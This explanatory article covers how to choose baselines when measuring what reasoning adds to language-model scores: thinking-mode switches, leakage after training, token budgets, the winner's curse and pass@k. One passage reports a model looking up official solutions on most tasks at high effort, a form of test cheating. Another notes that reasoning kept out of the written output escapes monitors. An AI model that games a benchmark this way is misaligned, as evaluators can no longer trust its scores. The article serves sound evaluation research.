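Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, reported results for two of these baselines. They tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off on AIME24 (the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition), MATH500 (500 easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For the separate-model baseline, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size. Scores are in per cent and uplifts in percentage points.

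| Test | Qwen3-8B thinking | Qwen3-8B off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Uplift over "off" | Uplift over the separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 39.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 | 92.8 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 9.9 | 32.9 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 47.9 | 30.2 | 11.2 | 29.0 |

On MATH500, changing the baseline more than triples the apparent benefit of reasoning, even though the reasoning model and its score stay the same.

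Part of the explanation is that Qwen3-8B kept reasoning with thinking mode off. It wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME24 problem, compared with 11,395 in thinking mode. AIME answers are whole numbers no larger than 999, so nearly all of those 4,062 tokens must have been working or padding. Some answers contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which are typical of a model's private reasoning. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, sorted the outputs of three sizes of Qwen3 into those with no reasoning, those with reasoning in the visible answer and those with reasoning in the designated reasoning block. It found reasoning in the visible answer in 92 to 100% of the outputs produced with thinking mode off, depending on the model and the test.

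The prompt makes that result less surprising. In the AIME24 example that Wang and colleagues print, the question opens by asking the model to "reason step by step", even though reasoning was switched off in the settings. This instruction is so common in mathematics benchmarks that evaluators may forget about it, and anyone building a free-length baseline should decide deliberately whether to keep it.

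Wang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pure non-thinking model because it never wrote "wait" or anything similar. But it wrote 1,729 tokens per AIME24 problem, also far more than an answer needs. None of the three columns of scores comes from a model that gives only an answer.

The two models also come from different generations, and something other than reasoning may make Qwen3 better at mathematics. A second experiment by the same researchers controls for this. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. One copy saw only long reasoning, another saw only short solutions, and the third saw a mixture of both, with a switch between them. On MATH500, the copy with the switch scored 86.1% with reasoning on and 77.4% with it off, a difference of 8.7 points. The copy trained only on short solutions scored 53.1%, which is 33.0 points below the score with reasoning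 on. These differences are close to the 9.9 and 32.9 points in the table, so the age of Qwen2.5 is probably not the main reason for the larger uplift on this test.

The amount of leftover reasoning varied by test. On MATH500, the copy with the switch wrote 2,971 tokens per answer in its "off" mode, about seven times as many as the copy trained on short solutions. On AIME24, it wrote only 854 tokens and scored 5.0%, not far above the other copy's 2.3%. The amount also depended on how the developer had trained the switch, so it can differ greatly between hybrid models. The researchers cut the average "off" answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 by using more examples, including a larger share of short solutions, and teaching long reasoning before the switch.

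### A "non-thinking" model that thinks

A separate model labelled "non-thinking" can be a badly misleading baseline, because it may still write long answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in *Path-Lock Expert*. It wrote 9,932 tokens per AIME24 problem and solved 63.3% of the problems. The hybrid Qwen3-4B solved 68.0% with thinking on and 23.3% with it off. The measured gain from reasoning in Qwen3-4B is therefore 44.7 points over its own "off" mode, 4.7 points over Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 61.3 points over the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

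The 4.7 figure is useful for deciding whether to switch models. A user who already has Qwen3-4B-Instruct has little to gain on such problems by switching to the hybrid model with thinking on. Given the output lengths, though, the figure is not a sound measure of the value of reasoning.

In its main experiment, *Path-Lock Expert* tried to separate a hybrid model's thinking and non-thinking modes more cleanly. In an ordinary hybrid model, both modes share all the weights. The split design gave each layer two copies of one large component, the feed-forward network, with one copy for each mode. The researchers trained both designs on the same 54,000 examples, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME24 with thinking on, the ordinary design scored 61.3% and the split design 60.0%. With thinking off, the ordinary design scored 35.3% and the split design 44.7%. The uplift from reasoning was therefore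 about 26 points in the ordinary design and about 15 in the split one, even though they scored about the same with thinking on.

The split design's answers also contained far fewer hesitation words with thinking off, 0.35 per answer instead of 6.01. The model probably still worked through the problems, since its answers averaged 4,101 tokens, half the length of the ordinary design's but about as long as those of Qwen3-8B in its "off" mode. Its better score is therefore not evidence that reasoning less helped. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 9-point difference in "off" scores corresponds to about three of them.

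### Training that turns reasoning back on

Light fine-tuning is also an elicitation technique, and some researchers apply it to hybrid models in the non-thinking mode, hoping to get better answers without long reasoning. They usually report the gain over the same mode before training. In 2026, two groups investigated the source of that gain, and both found that much of it was the model's existing reasoning coming back. They call this thinking leakage.

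Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested three hybrid models on 120 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. Qwen3-8B solved 17.8% with thinking off and 55.7% with it on. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that reached right answers, to train it with thinking off. After this training, it solved 47.2% with thinking still off, and its answers had grown from about 4,300 tokens to 9,300.

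To find out whether the model had gone back to thinking, the researchers needed a measure of thinking that did not depend on the switch. They used the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next as the model processes a token. They took layer 20 of 36 and averaged its activations over everything the original model wrote in each mode. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

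v = average activation when thinking − average activation when not thinking

A model's position along v measures how close it is to thinking mode, with the original model at 0 when not thinking and at 1 when thinking. Training shifted the non-thinking average by about two-thirds of the distance from 0 to 1, almost exactly along v, but hardly moved the thinking average.

To test whether the shift caused the gain, Liu and Honavar used steering. They added v to the original, untrained model's activations at every token while it answered with thinking off. This raised its score from 17.8% to 33.5%. Adding 2v raised it to 45.1%, nearly the trained model's score.

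Steering shows that the shift is enough to produce most of the gain. It doesn't show that the trained model relied on it. For that they used counter-steering, which subtracts from the trained model as much of v as training had added. The score fell from 47.2% to 34.9%. The share of the gain that depended on the shift, which they call the leakage ratio, is then

(trained − counter-steered) / (trained − original) = (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 12.3 / 29.4 ≈ 42%

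Of the fifteen trained models audited, nine had both improved clearly and moved towards thinking. Across those nine, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. The other six had no substantial gain to divide.

Subtracting a random direction by the same rule left the trained Qwen3-8B at 45.5%, which suggests that the loss doesn't come simply from tampering with activations. In two cases where training had pushed a model away from thinking, counter-steering moved it back towards thinking and its score rose slightly. Counter-steering did make the models repeat themselves more, but 91% of the loss remained among answers that ended normally.

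The lower end of the range is still more trustworthy than the upper end, because counter-steering raised the share of answers stuck in repetition from 4.8% to 28.2% in the model with the 79% ratio, but only from 2.2% to 4.5% in the model with the 42% ratio. The ratios could also be too low, since a single direction may not capture all of the leakage. Liu and Honavar avoid describing the rest of the gain as new ability.

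Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They also trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and its score on 90 AIME problems rose from 18.9% to 41.1%. They then identified an eight-dimensional part of the activations, out of thousands of dimensions, that separates the two modes. Replacing this part in the trained model with the original model's version lowered the score to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain. The reverse swap raised the original model's score to 30.0%, transferring half of the gain. Swapping a different eight-dimensional part removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. Each score comes from only 180 attempts, so these percentages are rough.

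They also multiplied the changes that training made to the weights by up to three. At triple strength, the model wrote the marker that closes a block of reasoning near the end of 51% of its answers, even though the prompt had already closed the block. The original model never did this in 1,260 answers. This difference is hard to explain unless training was reviving the thinking mode.

The reward in this training depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly encourage longer reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it did so indirectly. Among several attempts at the same question, the correct ones tended to resemble thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded thinking.

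The 29.4-point gain in Liu and Honavar's experiment is real for someone who has to run the model with thinking off, but it is misleading as evidence that training made the model more capable, because the original model could already reach 55.7% with thinking on. The trained model uses about half as many tokens as the original model's thinking mode. That may be a useful saving, but confirming it would require comparing the trained model with the original model's thinking mode at several token budgets.

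Such training also changes the baseline for anyone who tests the model later. Suppose a developer released the trained Qwen3-8B, and its score with thinking on stayed at 55.7%. An evaluator who compared its scores with thinking on and off would find that reasoning added 8.5 points, whereas the same test on the original model gives 37.9 points.

### When the model may only answer

Stopping the model from writing out its reasoning closes off this route. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) They used 43 benchmarks and prevented reasoning with a prompt written for each benchmark and limits on the output format.

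They express ability as a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for a question that the model gets right half the time. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against human solving time and find where it crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 the horizon is about three minutes. Horizons have doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Some of the human times were measured, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the others.

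So even an answer-only baseline does not remove all reasoning. Models can do some reasoning internally, without writing any text, and newer models can do more of it. But this ability is growing more slowly than the ability to reason in writing. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time with an earlier estimate of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason freely, and attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The two estimates come from different tasks, but they suggest that written reasoning has been improving results by a growing amount. An estimate of that improvement from a 2024 model is probably too low for a current one.

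Ward and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, partly because forced short answers are unfamiliar to reasoning models and better elicitation might raise the scores. An experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, whose research they extend, supports the second reason. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when Greenblatt also added meaningless filler text, such as a run of numbers. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt had the same effect.

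Neither addition gives the model new information. They probably help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, whatever they contain. The answer-only baseline can therefore be under-elicited too. Adding filler to the baseline prompt lowers any estimate of what written reasoning adds to Opus 4.5 on these problems by 6 points, even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

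This kind of measurement is also becoming harder to repeat. GPT-5.5 accepts "none" as a reasoning effort level, but GPT-6 Astra does not. Restricting the answer's format cannot stop a model from reasoning in a hidden block first.

### The argument for subtracting the two scores

People who subtract the "off" score from the "on" score and call the result the value of reasoning are relying on an argument like this:

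1. With the switch on, the model reasons before it answers.
2. With the switch off, the model does not reason.
3. The switch changes nothing else that affects the score.
4. Therefore the difference between the scores is what reasoning is worth.

Premise 1 is nearly true. Current Claude models skip reasoning on some simple requests, even when it is switched on. On those tasks, the difference between reasoning on and off measures the value of letting the model reason, just as the uplift from an optional tool measures the value of making the tool available.

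Premise 3 is often false, but an evaluator can correct many of the problems by matching the effort level and randomness setting and by checking that tool calls still run. Repetition is harder to correct. In Liu and Honavar's tests, 7.9% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers got stuck in repetition with thinking off, against 1.1% with it on. For MiniCPM4.1-8B, which they also tested, the figures were 31.7% and 0.4%, so part of that model's apparent gain from reasoning may come from getting stuck less often.

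Premise 2 fails, and no change of settings will make it true while the model's output length is unlimited. GPT-OSS-20B detected reasoning in almost every answer Qwen3 gave with reasoning switched off, and training in that mode can bring back much more of it.

Without premise 2, we can still draw a weaker conclusion, that the difference between the scores is what the extra reasoning adds to the reasoning already in the answer. A user needs to know this difference when deciding whether to turn thinking on. For Qwen3-8B, turning it on uses about 7,300 more tokens per problem on AIME24 and raises the score by 39 points. On MATH500, it uses about 3,400 more and raises the score by 10 points. The difference in scores doesn't show whether repeated attempts with thinking off would help more, which requires comparing the two approaches at the same number of tokens.

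The difference does not measure how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Safety researchers care about this because the people and programs that monitor a model can read its reasoning only if it is written down. Evaluators who want to measure it need the answer-only baseline, with filler or repeated problems included if those raise the score.

The "off" score can be too high because of leftover reasoning or too low because of repetition, so treating the difference as a minimum does not save the original conclusion. *Path-Lock Expert* showed that a differently built "off" mode can score 9 points higher with shorter answers. Evaluators who publish an "off" score should also report the average answer length and the share of answers that got stuck in repetition, so that readers can judge which error is likely to be larger.

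## Reference points when varying a setting such as reasoning tokens

Many users set reasoning somewhere between off and full strength. Evaluators often look for the best amount with a grid search, which means trying a set of values and comparing the scores. For example, they might run the same tasks with reasoning limits of 0, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Removing a tool leaves one obvious baseline, but a setting such as reasoning tokens has many possible baselines. Six token limits, for example, form 15 pairs, and each pair can give a different uplift. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data tasks, reports scores for many models at every effort level they offer. The table gives the mean scores of four of these models on 210 tasks, then the gain from extra-high effort over each lower level.

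| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Gain over low | Gain over medium | Gain over high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 | 18.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Extra-high effort raises Opus 5.5's score by 26.9, 9.9 or 4.0 points, depending on which effort setting it is compared with. The reference point also changes which model seems to benefit most, since Opus 5.5 gains the most over low effort and GPT-6 Sol gains the most over high effort.

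### Zero, the default, current practice and the usual budget

A reasoning limit of zero, where a model accepts one, is the removal baseline again, with the same risk that the model reasons in its answer. It shows whether reasoning helps at all, but it is little use for choosing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. It also may not be the cheapest setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning set to "none" and 5.4 at "low". It had to re-read a growing history at each call, so "none" cost 4.58 times as much as "low".

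The developer's default is what users get if they leave the setting alone, so it is the right baseline for measuring what they would gain by changing it. But developers may choose a default for speed or price, and they change it between models, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 5 began to reason by default. Some defaults are also much further from the model's best than others. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out experiments, and part of its score depends on the ranges that a model gives for its results. On this part, Claude Opus 5.5 did 23 times better at maximum effort than at its default, and GPT-6 Astra did 2.1 times better. With both at maximum, Opus 5.5's score was 1.9 times worse than Astra's. These figures imply that it was about 21 times worse with both at their defaults, so anyone comparing the defaults would greatly underrate Opus 5.5.

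A team deciding whether to pay for more reasoning should start with the current-practice baseline, which is the setting it uses now. If it already runs Opus 5.5 at high effort, the relevant figure in the table is 4.0 points. Other readers need to know how many tokens a setting allows, because the same label can mean different amounts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a "high" setting for Anthropic's models that allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, which would be close to the bottom of the range in AISI's Inspect software.

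The usual budget in published work is the reference point for testing whether earlier evaluations stopped too soon. That question matters when someone relies on those evaluations' scores to rule out a dangerous ability. The usual budget is hard to establish because many publications don't report theirs.

### Tokens per reply and tokens per run

A reasoning limit caps the tokens a model may write in each reply before it answers or calls a tool. A run limit caps all the tokens the model reads and writes from start to finish. Evaluators call both "token budgets", but the numbers are not comparable, because an agent re-reads its history at every call.

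Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and the model writes 2,000 tokens per call, all of which stay in the context. After 50 calls, the model has written 100,000 tokens and read 2.95 million. A limit of 3 million tokens for the run would stop it at about that point, even though the model never writes more than 2,000 tokens in one call.

Raising the limit per reply can make a run use up its total budget. In *SciResearch-Eval*, some of Opus 5.5's runs at maximum effort reached the budget before submitting an answer, and the researchers repeated those runs with twice the budget. Longer reasoning also fills a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, sooner. In *Argo-Bench*, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1 at low effort, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. Its context window is shorter than the other models', and it accounted for all 65 runs that filled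 the window. It may therefore have scored lower at high effort than at medium because it ran out of space, not because it reasoned worse.

### Going beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, kept the limit per reply fixed and studied the limit per run. Their main experiment tested three generations of two model families, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, on five benchmarks. Every model ran at a high effort setting with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Earlier work had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks at that amount. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older turns with a summary so that the run could continue. Each model made ten runs at each task, five with feedback from the scaffold on whether its submissions were right and five without.

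| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain beyond the usual budget (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
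| HealthBench Hard (medical answers) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a limit of up to 100 million tokens.

The researchers didn't have to run a separate test for each budget. They gave each run the full limit and noted how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best score. They could then calculate the score at any smaller budget t:

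score at budget t = (sum of the best scores that runs had reached by t) / (number of runs)

Plotting this for every t gives a cumulative curve, equivalent to a very fine grid, from a single set of runs. This method assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. The curve also can't fall, because a run still counts as solved if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission was counted. They fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes found a good answer and then abandoned it. The curves therefore show what someone who can recognise a right answer could get from the model, which is more than an ordinary user would get.

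To estimate the usual token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources, such as papers, system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit. They found published token limits for FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Terminal-Bench evaluations instead use time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 50 to 250 turns. The researchers converted these limits to tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached each limit. They averaged the counts for each model and took the median across models.

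The gains in the table are measured from the top of each range. On SWE-Bench Pro, that means going from 16 million tokens to 30 million. The budget less than doubles, so a gain of 0.3 points is unsurprising. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, compares 1 million tokens with 10 million and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This second comparison is relevant to an evaluator who allows only 50 turns. The usual budget also changes over time. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath budget from 100,000 tokens to 1 million.

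The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of error nearly as wide as the gains. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks here, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. For Humanity's Last Exam, the usual limit of 64,000 tokens covers only output, but the curve also counts input, so the reference score is slightly too low and the gain slightly too large. The usual-budget scores also come from the study's own runs, which allowed repeated submissions, while most published evaluations that state a rule allow only one submission. The table therefore isolates the effect of more tokens, and the full difference from published practice is probably larger.

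### Whether the curve has flattened

If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with the slope at the cap:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) gives the slope, which is the gain per tenfold increase. The researchers treated a curve as still growing if its slope was at least 1 point, which requires a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling. This threshold is so low that two late successes are enough to meet it on Terminal-Bench, where each model made 430 runs in each feedback condition.

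By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Scores can level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability, while the newest levelled off after completing most of the steps.

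The evidence for larger budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI's later post estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for its successor.

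Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, because few attempts succeed, and rises again at large ones, because more of the money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a business, but it is less suitable for judging danger, since an attacker may be willing to pay much more for one success.

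### Feedback, and one long run or ten short ones

Two evaluators who use the same number of tokens can get different scores if only one tells the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best submission scored 25.2 points higher than the first with this feedback and 9.3 points higher without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success in the other three benchmarks. Feedback is realistic where a program can check the work, as in software, but few people who ask an expert-level question have someone to mark each attempt.

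The researchers also divided the same total between ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any of them solved it. At the full budget, this raised the average score on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
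| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On the last three benchmarks in the table, they did so only near the full budget, because a short run there often ends before the model has made progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six did worse than with a single run. Ten attempts also give a lenient grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer. When the researchers checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, they found that their grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong submissions.

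### When more reasoning lowers the score

Unlike the cumulative curves, scores on an ordinary grid can fall as reasoning gets longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% when the prompt included probabilities and to about 80% when it included code.

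One study varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The first test requested a particular budget in the prompt. The second set no budget, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The first test is better evidence that length causes errors, because a model with no set budget may write more when it is already confused. The two tests gave different results on a set of logic puzzles. With no set budget, Opus 4's longer answers were consistently less accurate, but larger budgets first raised its accuracy, then lowered it, then raised it again. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used only the second test, so its results leave the same doubt about whether length causes errors. It found longer answers less accurate for every model and benchmark once the context contained misleading material.

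These results don't show that reasoning usually hurts. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on the questions with Python code. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led several of them to give too much weight to sleep and stress and too little to hours of study, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

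Kapoor and colleagues compared higher with lower reasoning on more ordinary tasks, including web browsing, coding and customer service, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their count of 21 out of 36 includes ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, about 18 of the 36 would fail to improve by chance, and 21 is well within the normal variation around that. The result is a good reason to doubt that more reasoning always helps, but weak evidence that it reduces accuracy. The "high" setting of 4,096 tokens was also small by current standards.

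Results from 2026 mostly show gains that shrink as effort rises, with some reversals. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial reasoning tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 35.0% at low effort and 50.6% at maximum. Going from low to medium added 4.4 points for 28,300 more output tokens per task, and going from high to maximum added 6.1 points for 105,100 more. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can choose the right meaning of a word, GPT-5.5 already scored 95.0% at low effort and gained only 0.6 points at the highest level, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven.

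Time pressure is one plausible reason why more reasoning can lower performance. *LOLPlay* (2026) had models play the video game League of Legends, which continues while they reason. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. No model in the test completed more tasks at high effort than at low, but the numbers are small and the experiment did not isolate the effect of delay.

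Other reversals may be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. This drop of 3.4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is 4.0 points by the formula for shared tasks. When they repeated each run four times on another benchmark, tasks flipped from success to failure about as often as chance would predict.

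Higher effort can also raise a score because the model cheats more often. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Evaluators who run a grid should therefore read transcripts from both the lowest and highest effort settings, since a check at low effort would have missed most of the cheating here.

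### Why the best setting looks too good

Suppose a team tries ten reasoning limits that are all equally good, with a true score of 50% at each. It tests each limit on different tasks, and every measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Some scores will come out above 50% and others below, and the team will naturally pick the highest. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about

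1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points

more than it deserves. If the team had fixed one of the limits in advance as its baseline, it would on average report an uplift of 4.6 points when there was none. If it compared the best limit with the worst, it would on average report 9.2.

This is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of settings. With the same standard error, the average overstatement is 1.7 points for two settings, 3.5 for five and 5.6 for twenty.

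Real differences between the settings reduce it, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that covers both cases:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across settings, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum, 1.54 for ten settings. When all settings are equally good, h² is 0 and the formula gives 4.6 points again. If the real differences and the noise each have a standard deviation of 3 points, then σ is 4.2, h² is one half, and the overstatement is 3.3 points.

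Running every setting on the same tasks also reduces the overstatement, because the effect of drawing an easy set cancels out when comparing ten settings, just as it does when comparing two. If the scores at any two limits have a correlation of 0.6, as the two conditions in the invented experiment do, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6) and falls from 4.6 points to 2.9.

A team can run into the same problem with a single new setting if it keeps the setting only when it appears to raise the score. If the setting actually lowers the score by 3 points and the test has a standard error of 3 points, the setting will look worse in most tests, and the team will reject it. When it looks better, the measured effect will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

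### Checking the winner on held-out tasks

The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of tasks and measure the uplift on another. After the grid search, the team runs both the winning setting and the baseline on held-out tasks. The luck that helped the winner in the search doesn't carry over to these tasks, so the comparison is fair. Rerunning only the winner would not be enough, because its new score and the baseline's old one would come from different tasks. The baseline's old score may also be too high if the team tuned the baseline as well.

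The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning and reporting on the same data as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping groups: 2 to 5 tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large set doesn't need to use 70% of it for tuning.

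In the invented experiment, the rule leaves only a quarter of the 200 tasks, or 50, for the final comparison, which is too few. If the pattern of gains and losses stayed the same, the standard error of the uplift would double from 3.1 points to 6.2, and the 95% interval for a 10-point gain would run from about −2 to 22. The team would be protected against the winner's curse but couldn't tell whether Python helped. Holding out 100 tasks would give an interval from about 1.5 to 18.5. Adding only Python leaves little to tune, so the team can hold out at least that many. A search over twenty reasoning limits needs more tuning tasks, and probably a larger set.

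Repeating each held-out task several times would narrow the interval somewhat. Tasks that use the same data file should all go into the same group. Otherwise, the team will have tuned its settings on files that it later uses for the final test.

The network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. Without that record, a reader who sees only the best score from a search can't tell whether it was the best of two settings or twenty, and so doesn't know whether to expect luck to have added 1.7 points or 5.6.

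## The same resources spent another way

A gain that holds up on held-out tasks may still come only from extra computation. Most elicitation techniques make a model write more or try more often, which usually raises scores whatever the extra text is for. An equal-compute baseline tests for this by giving a simpler method the same amount of computation. If the simpler method gains as much, extra computation is enough to explain the uplift, and there is no evidence that the technique's design contributed.

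Suppose the model in the invented experiment uses twice as many tokens per task with Python as without it. The team could use the same number of tokens to let the model try each task twice without Python. The original scores don't show how well that would work. If the model solves the same 100 tasks every time, a second attempt adds nothing and the score stays at 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it will solve about 75% of them in at least one of two attempts, above the 60% it reached with Python. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, so the team has to run the second attempts. It also needs a way to choose between the two answers.

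### Attempts, votes and checkers

The usual simple baselines all run the model several times on the same task and then reduce the answers to one. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common answer. It uses only the model's own answers, but those answers must be able to match exactly, as numbers and letters do, so it rarely works for code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Voting also needs at least three attempts, since two that disagree produce a tie.

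The alternative is to choose an answer with a checker, such as a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or a model that grades the answers.

Many papers instead report how often at least one of k attempts is right, a figure known as pass@k. If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them were right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong.

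Pass@k and voting can give very different results from the same attempts. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a vote succeeds when more than half of the attempts are right. With five attempts:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority vote is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
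| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

Voting makes the model more reliable on tasks it usually gets right and less reliable on tasks it usually gets wrong. When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half the votes, so voting can help even on some tasks the model gets right less than half the time. Pass@k rises on every task that the model has any chance of solving, even by luck. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten guesses is right 94% of the time.

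Pass@k is a fair baseline only if something can recognise the right answer when the model is in use, as software tests can. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a model answering the 2025 AIME problems with reasoning switched off. At least one attempt was right on 53.7% of the problems, but a majority vote was right on only 33.3%. It would be unfair to compare a technique's single answer with the first figure.

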